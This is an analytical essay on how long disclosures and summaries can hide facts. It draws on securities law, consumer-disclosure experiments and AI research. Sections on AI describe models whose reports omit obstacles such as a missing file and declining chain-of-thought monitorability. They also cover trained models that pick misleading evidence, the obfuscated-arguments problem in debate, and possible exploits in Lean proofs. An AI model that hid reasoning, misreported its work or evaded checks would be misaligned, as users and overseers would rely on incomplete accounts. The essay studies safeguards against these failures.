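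OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this lack of control a reassuring limitation. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitoring was substantially less effective for its GPT-6 Astra model than for an earlier model, Sol, according to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI attributed the decline to greater general ability, not to Astra's design.

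The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models can also better control what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. AISI found that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning as evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI expected.

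The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its chain of thought keeps as much information as possible about what it goes on to do. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and it improved ordinary models on three benchmarks. But developers have a strong incentive to keep lowering perplexity, because doing so makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong contributor draganover asks the leading companies to publish, alongside their perplexity scores, how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

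A faster reader or a better index will help an overseer if an agent writes too much, but not if the agent never writes down the deciding step.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Reading a report in full doesn't help if the reader can't recognize its mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't need to follow everything.

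Suppose one system presents an argument with 1,000 steps, each building on the last, and step 700 is wrong. An opponent who knows this can lead the judge to it by halving:

1. The opponent accepts what the argument has established by step 500, so the error must come later.
2. She rejects what it claims to have established by step 750, so the error must lie between the two.
3. The two sides keep splitting the remaining stretch until only one step is left, and the judge examines it.

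Narrowing an argument of a thousand steps to a single step takes about ten halvings, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, and an argument of a million steps would take about 20. The judge reads a handful of intermediate claims and one step, so even a very long argument requires little reading.

Beth Barnes and Christiano found a gap in this scheme and described it in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). The halving works only if the opponent knows where the error is. Someone can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible and neither side can find the flawed step. The opponent may have excellent reasons to think the conclusion is false, but at each halving she has to guess where the error is.

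Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. He divides its possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, range by range, that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal any factor, and finding one can be far harder, so an opponent can know that the debater is wrong and still be unable to identify a false claim.

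If exactly one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Rejecting every long argument that might hide an error would mean rejecting sound ones too, because they can look the same. Unlike someone who buries a document, whoever wrote the argument may not know where the flaw is, and so might be unable to point it out even after admitting that it exists.

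Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability of being true and doesn't have to locate an error. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim until the judge can decide a claim directly.

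The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole argument without locating the flaw. If she gives each of 1,000 essential steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%

A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong cannot reliably show that any of these probabilities is inaccurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest side can win a debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. In earlier versions of debate, the honest side could need vastly more.

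The main assumption is *stability*, which means that small errors in the estimator's probabilities must not change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is far from stable. If the estimator raises each step's probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, a change that would be very hard to justify or dispute, the chance that the whole argument holds rises from 37% to 90%. An honest prover must therefore find an argument that doesn't depend on a long chain of essential steps, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence. Some true claims may have no such argument. The theorem also covers only how the two sides could play, and doesn't guarantee that training would produce systems that play that way.

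Formal proofs avoid the halving problem because Lean's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess which one to examine. The problem matters for arguments that Lean can't check, such as a long case that a new model is safe to release.

### Deliberate burying and mere excess

An AI system could deliberately hide a fact in a long output, but most of this evidence points to excess length rather than concealment. Training favors long answers for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and agents produce huge amounts of code because people ask them to.

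The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to showing deliberate burying, since the trained models selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were hard to check. But nobody had instructed or deliberately trained them to mislead, and the researchers describe the effect as unintended. They also tried a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had been almost perfect at spotting programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the models in this experiment it did little better than guessing. The models may have had no plan to deceive that it could detect, or it may work only on the kind of deception its designers had tested it on.

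An AI agent could easily hide something in a huge Lean proof, for instance by exploiting a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on the checkers that would have to detect this, wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent try it unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is only one expert's experience, and a successful attempt might escape notice.

There is better evidence that models withhold information. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models' replies to follow-up questions revealed less than the reasoning behind them, and OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with users. This is closer to omission than to burying. The tests also show why the chain of thought matters for judging intent. It is a model's closest equivalent to the private messages that showed what the prosecutors in the Nejad case had discussed. This evidence will become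 scarcer as models write down less of their reasoning.

Developers' published rules for their models cover burying information more explicitly than most definitions of lying do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. They also forbid models to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis. A model that followed these rules would not bury a failed test in 40 pages of successes, hoping nobody would notice.

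Like Carson's definition of deception, though, these rules depend on what the model is trying to do. If a model puts the failed test on page 40 only because its training rewarded thoroughness, it has neither tried to create a false impression nor withheld anything. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want, but a sentence on page 40 arguably does that.

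## What a duty to summarize changes

An agent that also had to write a one-page summary couldn't so easily defend itself by saying that it had disclosed the failed test on page 40. If it left the test out of the summary, the user would naturally assume that nothing so important had gone wrong.

A summary saves readers from having to search for the important fact, but they have to trust whoever chose what went into it. In the earlier example, a reader with eight minutes for a 10,000-word document had a 20% chance of seeing any one fact. If she spends two of those minutes on a 500-word summary, she sees every fact in it but has time for only 15% of the full text. Her chance of seeing any fact the summary omits falls to 15%, or to zero if she stops after the summary.

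If *s* is the chance that the summary includes the fact she needs, her chance of seeing that fact is

*s* + 0.15 × (1 − *s*)

This is better than 20% when *s* is above about 6%. If she never reads on, *s* must be above 20%. Above these thresholds, even a poor summary is better than none, as long as its omissions are accidental. But a sender who wants to hide the fact will leave it out of the summary, which makes *s* zero.

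A sender who summarizes a disclosure takes a new risk. By Grice's maxims, the sender implies that the summary leaves out nothing as important as what it includes. If it omits an important fact, citing the page where that fact appears is a weaker defense, because critics can point to the omission.

### The Kaiser-Frazer earnings table

As early as 1952, an American court held a company responsible for the impression its summary gave. Kaiser-Frazer, a young carmaker, had agreed in February 1948 to sell 900,000 new shares at $11.50 each to three securities firms, which planned to resell them to the public at $13. Two of the firms, including Otis & Co., backed out on the day payment was due. Kaiser-Frazer sued Otis and won $3.1 million at trial. The deciding issue on appeal was a table in the prospectus that summarized the company's sales and earnings.

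| Period in 1947 | Profit |
|---|---|
| October to December, from the table | $13,415,861 |
| October and November, from the table | $9,406,478 |
| December, by subtraction | $4,009,383 |

The company had actually made about $900,000 in December. A stock count late that month had found more inventory than expected, so Kaiser-Frazer had been overstating its costs. It added the whole correction, about $3.4 million, to the last quarter's profit, although most of it belonged to earlier months. The full-year profit was about right.

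In *Kaiser-Frazer Corp. v. Otis & Co.* (1952), Kaiser-Frazer argued that the average reader wouldn't do the subtraction. Judge Augustus Hand of the Second Circuit replied that the reader would, because the company's record was so short that investors would look hard at its latest results. A footnote to the table mentioned "various substantial year end adjustments", including an increase in inventories, but Hand thought nobody who read it would realize that the December profit was less than a quarter of what the table indicated. He added that a proper footnote could easily have explained where the money came from.

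The court was strict about the remedy too. Otis's representatives knew the true December figure and had apparently helped to prepare the prospectus, so they were not deceived. Hand still refused to enforce the contract, and Kaiser-Frazer lost its $3.1 million, because the public would have bought the shares relying on that prospectus.

In the Werner case, by contrast, the judge excused a missing number because shareholders could work it out from four documents. Both courts assumed that investors would do the arithmetic, but in Kaiser-Frazer they would have got the wrong answer. The Kaiser-Frazer ruling doesn't establish that a summary must mention every important fact in the full document. The table in that case created a false impression, and the only correction the court discussed was a vague footnote. In *Greenapple v. Detroit Edison Company*, the same court later considered a utility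 that had listed a financing cost under "other income", as federal rules required. It read that entry together with the prospectus's other references to the item and found nothing misleading. A clear explanation elsewhere can therefore still keep a summary from being misleading.

### Who has to summarize, and at what length

The EU's Prospectus Regulation, in the version that EUR-Lex (2026) dates to June, requires most prospectuses to have a summary of no more than seven sides of A4 paper. The summary may describe at most 15 risks and can't refer readers to other parts of the prospectus. Its sections come in a fixed order, with headings such as "What are the key risks that are specific to the issuer?" At 500 words a side and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, seven sides take 14 minutes to read, so someone with eight minutes would get through 57% of them.

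The regulation also limits what goes into the rest of the document. A prospectus may not include risks that are generic or serve only as disclaimers, which would exclude many of the defensive warnings that American companies add. Two simplified prospectuses for shares are limited to 50 and 75 sides, not counting the summary and material incorporated from other documents. More detailed rules on format and order took effect in August, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of commission delegated regulation implementing key prospectus reforms*.

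Investors can sue over the summary alone only if it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the rest of the prospectus, or if it fails to give key information "when read together with the other parts of the prospectus". The last condition is ambiguous. It could mean that a court compares the summary with the full text to see whether the company left something important out of the summary. Or it could mean that the company is liable only if the information is missing from both, which would still let it bury a fact on page 90. The first reading makes more sense, because a company that leaves key information out of the entire prospectus is already exposed to a claim over the prospectus itself. Much also depends on national law, and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has reported on whether the EU should harmonize those laws further.

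The summary must also warn investors to base any decision on the prospectus as a whole. The warning protects companies, but most investors won't follow it.

Other laws apply the same idea more loosely. A 2014 EU regulation requires firms to write a short key information document for packaged investments they create for ordinary savers. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a concise, machine-readable summary of their terms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Developers of the most capable models can also sign a code of practice that commits them to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. California's SB 53,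 signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

| Duty, as adopted | Who writes the summary | Length limit | Consequence of a bad summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU prospectus | The company selling the securities | 7 sides, 15 risks | Investors can sue, within limits |
| EU key information document | The firm that creates the investment | 3 sides | Investors can sue, within limits |
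| Digital Services Act | The platform or search engine | None | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, training content | The AI developer | None | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI code of practice | The AI developer | None | No separate penalty, since signing is voluntary |
| SB 53 | The AI developer | None | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

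In every row, the party writing the summary is describing its own conduct or product. Only the two investment documents have a page limit, so a "concise" summary of a platform's terms could still be too long for most of its users.

Readers also have to trust summaries more under the AI duties than under the others. An investor who doubts a summary can read the prospectus, but someone who doubts a developer's summary of a risk assessment often can't read the assessment, because SB 53 requires publication only of the summary, and under the code of practice the full reports go to the regulator. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general could argue, much as Hand did, that an omission gave a false impression, but would need the underlying assessment to prove it.

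### What readers learn from a summary

The best evidence that summaries can work comes from a British guide for businesses, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The government commissioned the team to test 18 ways of presenting terms online. Roughly 300 to 600 people saw each version, then answered questions about the terms and earned a small reward for each correct answer.

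| Change | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer summary on a checkout page | 42% | 58% |
| Summary with icons on the same page | 42% | 57% |
| Full terms in a scrolling box on the same page | 42% | 54% |
| Summary table above a full phone contract | 56% | 57% |
| Worked examples beside some of a booking site's terms | 39% | 39% |

The last two rows don't show that both formats improved understanding of some terms and reduced understanding of others. People who saw the summary table did 7% better on the terms in it and 7% worse on the others. The worked examples improved understanding of the terms they illustrated by 10% and reduced understanding of the rest by 7%.

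The summaries on the checkout page probably did better because they had no other reading to displace. Without them, shoppers saw only a link to the terms, which very few clicked. People who got the phone contract had the full text in front of them, and the table seems to have drawn their attention to some terms at the expense of others, much as the reading-budget model predicts. A company with something to hide can exploit this by writing an accurate table that leaves out the worst term, making readers less likely to notice that term than if there had been no table.

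Shorter texts and simpler words helped less than one might expect. Cutting a contract from 1,400 words to 700 didn't improve understanding, though it presumably saved time. Rewriting a policy for a reading age of 14 helped only people with fewer qualifications, who did 16.9% better. People gave slightly worse answers when they had to click on headings to see the details of a summary.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, got much more discouraging results from people who had no reward for reading. Respondents took what they thought was a medical survey about risky sexual behavior. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they saw either a blank screen, as a control, or one of six versions of a privacy notice that followed official advice on clear writing and layout to different degrees. The notice warned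 that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. Clearer versions had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed. Chilton reported that people, including the control group, were "very pleased with our policy".

Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, so the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data, to reassure skeptical colleagues. Their finding is a serious problem for warning boxes like those Ayres and Schwartz propose, which depend on people reacting to a surprising term when they see one.

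Another experiment the law school describes may explain part of the indifference. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit passages from the privacy policies of Facebook and Google. The wording made no measurable difference, even though people appeared to read closely. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when the passage they read was vague. They seem to have relied on what they already assumed about such companies, and a better summary can't easily change those assumptions.

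Investors choosing funds behaved similarly, but a summary saved them time. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) asked 186 Harvard staff members to divide two imaginary portfolios of $100,000 among real funds. The participants earned about $100 each, depending on how their choices later performed. Some received the full prospectuses, which can run to hundreds of pages. Others received summaries of two to four pages, in a format the SEC had just proposed. The two groups chose funds with similar fees and past returns, but those with summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 for the others.

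The summaries didn't correct an expensive mistake. Half of the participants knew their investment would last only one month, so they should have avoided funds that charge a large fee for buying or selling. They chose funds with fees two percentage points higher than necessary, which would have to beat the cheapest fund by about 2% in a single month to make up the difference. The summary listed the fee near the top, but these people either overlooked it or didn't understand what it meant for them.

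The experiment also showed, unintentionally, that summaries need checking. The researchers had no reason to mislead anyone, yet they made mistakes in the summaries for two of the 20 funds. They had to discard the data from 125 of the 314 people they had recruited because of errors in the materials.

### The case for giving up on disclosure

Some scholars see results like these as a reason to abolish most disclosures rather than keep repairing them. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider set out this view in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) reviews the book and reconstructs its argument.

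Lawmakers usually require disclosure when an inexperienced person faces a complicated decision, such as choosing a mortgage. They assume that she wants to decide carefully and will use whatever information she gets. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that most people dislike making decisions and make them quickly, with little information. One study they cite found that half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. Each disclosure also takes attention away from the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing, and the judge Richard Posner said "I didn't read, I just signed" about his own closing.

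They answer proposals for summaries by saying that "the complex isn't simple and can't easily be made so". American lenders have to state the cost of a loan as one figure, the annual percentage rate. This helps someone compare several 30-year fixed-rate loans, but not decide whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in exchange for a lower rate, or whether a long loan with small payments suits her better than a short one. These critics also expect any short form to grow, because adding one more item always looks harmless. The EU prospectus summary partly supports this. Amendments have added two environmental statements without raising the basic limit of seven sides, which leaves less room for everything else.

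Bubb accepts much of this criticism but not the conclusion. He argues that it applies to disclosures meant to support careful thought and has little bearing on those meant to work on quick, intuitive judgment. A grade or score may influence people who would never study the details, though he has objections to that approach too. He would replace the presumption against disclosure with rigorous tests of which disclosures work. The British trials support him, since a summary with questions and answers did far better than one with expandable headings. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider could respond that people who are paid for right answers and get 58% of them still don't understand the contract well enough to decide.

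Ben-Shahar (2017) testified to Congress that simplification had failed for decades and that lawmakers worried about data collection should look for remedies other than disclosure. That is good advice for a term that no sensible person would accept, because banning the term protects even people who read nothing. It is less useful for choices on which reasonable people differ, such as how much investment risk to take.

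A duty to summarize can have effects even when ordinary people don't read disclosures, though the debate also concentrates on whether they do. The duty forces the sender to decide which facts matter most and to put that judgment in writing, where a regulator, journalist or court can compare it with the full text. Kaiser-Frazer, for example, lost in court to a firm that its earnings table had not misled.

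### Summaries that AI systems write of their own work

An AI agent that finishes a long task usually ends with a short report, which is all that most users read. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they were less likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

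Suppose a user asks an agent for a company's average monthly sales and the October file is missing. An agent that reports "average monthly sales were $2.1 million" may have calculated correctly from the other 11 files, but the user will assume the figure covers 12 months, just as an investor would have assumed Kaiser-Frazer made $4 million in December. If the agent had mentioned the missing file on page 40 of a long report, a careful user could have found it. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that the models meant to hide the obstacles, but a user who relies on the closing report is uninformed whether they meant to or not.

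Users also often see a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. A fact then reaches the user only if the model includes it in its reasoning and the summarizer keeps it. If a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and a summarizer keeps 80% of those mentions, users see the hint mentioned in 20% of those cases. In the rest, they can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. Developers can still run monitors on the full text, so users lose more information than developers do.

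When models summarize other people's work, they often drop the qualifications. In a 2025 study of generalization bias, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 model-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the originals supported, even when told to be accurate. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do this less. But a missing "in mice" or "among patients under 40" is hard to notice, because the sentence reads well without it.

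### Safeguards

Fixed questions turn some omissions into false statements. An agent that has to answer "Which files could you not open?" must either list the missing file or give a wrong answer that somebody can check against the record. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that telling a model what to report helps. But somebody has to think of the questions in advance, and a form may make users less alert to problems it doesn't cover, as the British summary table did. Even the right question may not prevent concealment, since Kaiser-Frazer's table answered exactly the one investors would have asked.

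Linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage lets readers verify the sentence quickly, but it doesn't show them what the summary omits. A summary with 20 accurate, linked claims may even inspire more confidence than it deserves, because every check the reader makes will succeed. A summary should also make sense without its links, but writers can use them as an excuse to move the substance elsewhere, which is a good reason for the EU's ban on cross-references in prospectus summaries.

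Random audits are better at finding omissions, because the auditor starts from the full record instead of the summary. If an agent leaves out an obstacle in a share *p* of its reports, and an auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one omission is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 5% of reports have omissions, auditing 20 reports gives a 64% chance of finding one, and auditing 60 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume the auditor notices every omission. If each record has 50,000 words, one person needs 67 hours to read 20 of them. Audits are better at revealing a pattern of omissions than at stopping a particular one, since a developer that checks one report in 50 has only a 2% chance of examining any given report. The prospect of an audit may deter a company that could be fined, but auditing a model helps mainly if the developer uses the findings to change the model's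 instructions or training.

A second, independent model could write the report from the agent's whole record, which would remove the most obvious motive for a slanted selection, making the task look finished. The second model would need the automatic log of the agent's actions as well as the agent's own notes, since an obstacle the agent never wrote about may appear only in the log. If both models had similar training, they might overlook the same things.

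A separate party can also be less independent than it looks. Otis was a separate company that had agreed to pay nearly $3.9 million for its part of the Kaiser-Frazer shares, so it had good reason to want accurate figures. But it planned to resell those shares to the public, and its representatives apparently helped write the prospectus that hid the December profit. A developer that hires or trains the summarizer for its own agents has a similar interest in how the agents' work looks to customers. A summarizer working for the reader would not share that interest.

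## AI systems that read for the reader

A reader can also pick her own AI system to read a disclosure for her, so that the sender doesn't decide which parts she sees. A language model can read a 200-page prospectus in a minute or two, look for a particular clause and answer follow-up questions.

In the reading-budget model, a machine reads so fast that *f* equals 1 at almost any length. Two other chances matter instead. One is the chance *c* that the machine notices and reports a given passage. The other, if the author has split the fact in two, is the chance *j* that it connects the halves. The reader learns a fact stated in one place with probability *c*, and a split fact with probability

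*c* × *c* × *j*

Suppose *c* is 90% and *j* is 50%, and compare the machine with a person who has eight minutes:

| Reader | Fact in one place | Fact in two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 10,000 words | 20% | 4% |
| Person, 100,000 words | 2% | 0.04% |
| Machine, either length | 90% | about 40% |

The values of *c* and *j* are invented, but they illustrate why padding and scattering affect a machine reader differently. Making the document ten times longer barely lowers the machine's chance of finding the fact, while splitting the fact cuts that chance by more than half. A model that examines the earlier loan agreement page by page may find nothing alarming on page 4 or page 31.

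Missing context is harder to fix. Given both Enron's accounts and its proxy statement, an AI system could have identified Fastow as the unnamed executive in seconds, but it could not have found his gains in either document. The system also needs information about the reader. A general summary of a lease might leave out a ban on dogs, which matters only to a tenant with a dog.

### The case for smart readers

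*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) uses the term *smart reader* for a tool that reads and assesses contracts, disclosures and privacy policies. Such a tool can simplify legal language, adapt the explanation to the person, interpret a term and rank a contract against others.

*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), published in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of someone buying a tablet who meets a 108-word clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability". GPT-3, an early language model, explained it in 34 words, saying that California law applies, or local law for people in the UK. It left out a sentence excluding a United Nations convention on sales contracts, which few tablet buyers would miss. It also left out severability, the rule that the rest of the license survives if a court strikes down one part, until the buyer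 asked about it. She could ask because the word was in the heading, but someone who saw only the explanation would not have known to ask.

Lawmakers often justify consumer protection by pointing out that people don't read contracts. In their larger argument, Arbel and Becher suggest that if machines can do the reading, nonreading may be a technological problem more than an ethical one, and this justification could become obsolete. They accept that others, such as other kinds of market failure, would remain.

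Smart readers could also revive the informed-minority hypothesis, which failed for software licenses because far too few shoppers read them. An app on most people's phones could close much of that gap. But the hypothesis holds only if sellers can't tell readers from nonreaders. According to Jotwell's review of the article, companies might offer better terms to customers they expect to use a smart reader and worse terms to everyone else. Nonusers would then get no benefit from other customers' use of smart readers.

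Arbel and Becher also concede that people may not use these tools even if they are free. Someone who spends six seconds on a license screen may not want a summary of it either. A tool that ran in the background and interrupted only for unusual terms would require less effort. It would resemble the warning box that Ayres and Schwartz proposed, but would not depend on the seller's surveys.

### Contracts, privacy policies and filings

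In a later study, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher had several models simplify real consumer contracts. The simplified texts were 66.9% shorter and saved readers 14 minutes and 41 seconds. Another version of the abstract, in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, gives a reduction of 49%. It adds that the models sometimes presented information misleadingly or incorrectly and couldn't replace a lawyer, but could be useful for everyday transactions in which nobody would hire one.

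Arbel's website has a machine-written summary of the study with more detail. It gives the average reading time as 20 minutes and 45 seconds before simplification and about six minutes afterwards, so a person with eight minutes could finish. It also describes several mistakes:

| Original text | What the simplified version left out |
|---|---|
| Netflix's refund policy | That payments are nonrefundable only "to the extent permitted by the applicable law" |
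| *The Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause | The customer's right to complain to government agencies |
| Airbnb's privacy policy | The sharing of friend lists |

The omissions all favored the companies, which had no part in making them. For example, a Netflix customer with a legal right to a refund might not ask for one. The researchers also tested two tools on 11 "traps" in Spotify's terms. Both caught most of the traps but missed different ones, which is a good reason to use more than one model. The models date from around 2023, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

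The website also shows how a confident summary can mislead. Its machine-written summary of Arbel's *The Readability of Contracts* (2024) calls contracts "overwhelmingly unreadable" and describes a "readability crisis". But the law professor Hoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, describes what appears to be the same study as finding that consumer contracts are about as easy to read as magazine articles, though long. If Hoffman is right, the summary reversed the main result for consumer contracts, and nothing in its wording would warn a reader. The site labels its summaries as automatically generated and tells people to rely on the papers. The list of mistakes in the Netflix and Airbnb texts deserves some caution for the same reason, but anyone can check it against the clauses.

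Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, provide firmer numbers. They went through the GDPR and nine American state laws and found 34 kinds of content that at least one of them requires in a privacy policy, such as the purposes of collecting data. Then they had Llama 3.1, a model from 2024 that anyone can download, judge whether passages from real policies contained each one. They scored it with a standard measure:

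F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Recall* is the share of the relevant passages that the model found, and *precision* is the share of the passages it picked that were relevant. The model's combined score averaged 0.94 across all 34 items, which is the score a model would get with 94% on both measures. No item scored below 0.84. Earlier automated methods averaged 0.74 on the items for which Xie and colleagues found a comparable test.

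More specific questions were harder. The model did well at recognizing that a company shared data for advertising (0.90) but badly at recognizing that it did so for personalization (0.54).

The test was also easier than reading a whole policy. For nearly every item, half of the test passages contained the required content, whereas most passages in a real policy are irrelevant to any given item. If a model wrongly flags 6% of irrelevant passages and its errors are independent, it has a 71% chance of flagging at least one passage in a 20-passage policy that doesn't contain the item. False alarms are easy to deal with, though, because the model also extracted the text it relied on, and a person can check a sentence in seconds. The perfect score for notices about selling biometric data is based on only one real example.

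Missed facts are a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues noticed that the model often overlooked items when they gave it a whole policy at once, so they cut each policy into segments of at most 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. This reduces how much the model reads at once but makes it harder to connect facts scattered across the policy, because the model never sees two distant passages together. PoliGraph, a tool from other researchers, links related statements from different parts of a policy, so it is better suited to finding these facts. Newer models handle long texts better, but irrelevant passages can still make them less accurate.

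Xie and colleagues applied their method to thousands of websites. At 17 minutes a policy, a person would need about seven working weeks just to read a thousand policies once, and longer to answer 34 questions about each. They found that policies commonly described what companies do with personal data but less often explained users' rights or how to exercise them. They didn't judge whether any site broke the law, since that depends on which laws apply to it. A model that reads only the policy can't determine whether the company does what it promises.

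For company filings, the best-known evidence has fallen apart. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had GPT-3.5 summarize parts of annual reports and transcripts of earnings calls. They defined *bloat* as the share of the text that disappeared:

bloat = (length of original − length of summary) / length of original

By this measure, a 10,000-word report with a 2,500-word summary is 75% bloat. The paper reported averages of about 75% for the annual reports and 69% for the calls. It also found that share prices followed the tone of the summaries more closely than that of the originals, and that bloat was associated with less efficient prices. In October 2025 the researchers withdrew the paper because one of them had tried to replicate key results and could not support the findings, so these results no longer count as evidence that AI summaries help investors.

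The amount of bloat under this definition depends on which model writes the summary, and better data would not fix that. Arbel's models produced summaries of very different lengths from similar instructions, so the same report could be 50% bloat by one model's summary and 80% by another's. A short summary also doesn't prove that the rest of the report was useless, because it may have left out a word that mattered, like the "substantial" that Baxter added to its warning about additional charges. Simpler software that compares each filing with the previous year's would have caught that word on the day Baxter filed.

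### Finding documents in lawsuits

Lawyers used machines to search large files long before language models existed. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit that partly concerned an accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%, partly because people who might have been to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" rather than an "accident".

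Later software learned from examples. In *technology-assisted review*, people mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses those decisions to find or rank others. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this with ordinary human review in 2011, using emails from Enron:

| Method | Relevant documents found (recall) | Selected documents that were relevant (precision) |
|---|---|---|
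| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Human review of every document | 59.3% | 31.7% |

With the software, people had to look at only 1.9% of the documents on average. At that rate, the 2.6 million pages in the Minnesota case would have been reduced to about 49,000. Three people could have read those in the 38 days available, while reading all the pages would have taken more than 140 people.

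Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest teams from a research competition, so their figures show what the method can achieve when skilled people use it. Even those teams missed, on average, almost a quarter of the relevant documents. That average is also a poor guide to whether the method would find the one document that a sender would most like to hide, which may be worded unlike all the others. Today's language models should be better at recognizing that an "unfortunate situation" was an accident, but these figures are too old to show how much better.

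### Who built the reader

A reader who relies on an AI system has to trust the company that made it, which is awkward if the same company issued the document. Someone who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's privacy policy, or Claude about Anthropic's, is using a system built by the company whose policy she wants to check. A shop could also put an assistant beside its terms. If Sears had done so in 2007, the assistant could have described the tracking program as "research software", as the invitation did, and answered only the questions customers thought to ask.

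*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* discusses software agents that would act for consumers in privacy matters and includes a section on preventing biased ones. Choosing a tool from a company unconnected to the one making the disclosure removes the most obvious bias, but people who use the same tool can still share its errors. Ten people who read different passages can make up for one another's gaps. If they all use the same model instead, they will get much the same summary, and if it omits an important fact, probably none of them will see it.

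Senders can write for the machine reader too, choosing wording that affects what a model reports while making little difference to a person.

### Less protection for nonreaders, or more duties for senders?

If almost anyone can have a document read for almost nothing, burying a fact should be less profitable. For example, the owner of the $2,000 car could expect $5,200 with a 200-page report when buyers found the value 20% of the time. If AI systems find it 94% of the time, she can expect only $2,240.

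The main excuse for not reading, lack of time, would also become weaker. If an AI system summarized each privacy policy's unusual terms in 100 words, reading a year's policies would take less than ten hours instead of about 410. A customer who ignored a free warning about a term would have less reason to complain about it. In lawsuits between companies with good software, judges could reasonably have less sympathy for a lawyer who complains only about the volume of documents.

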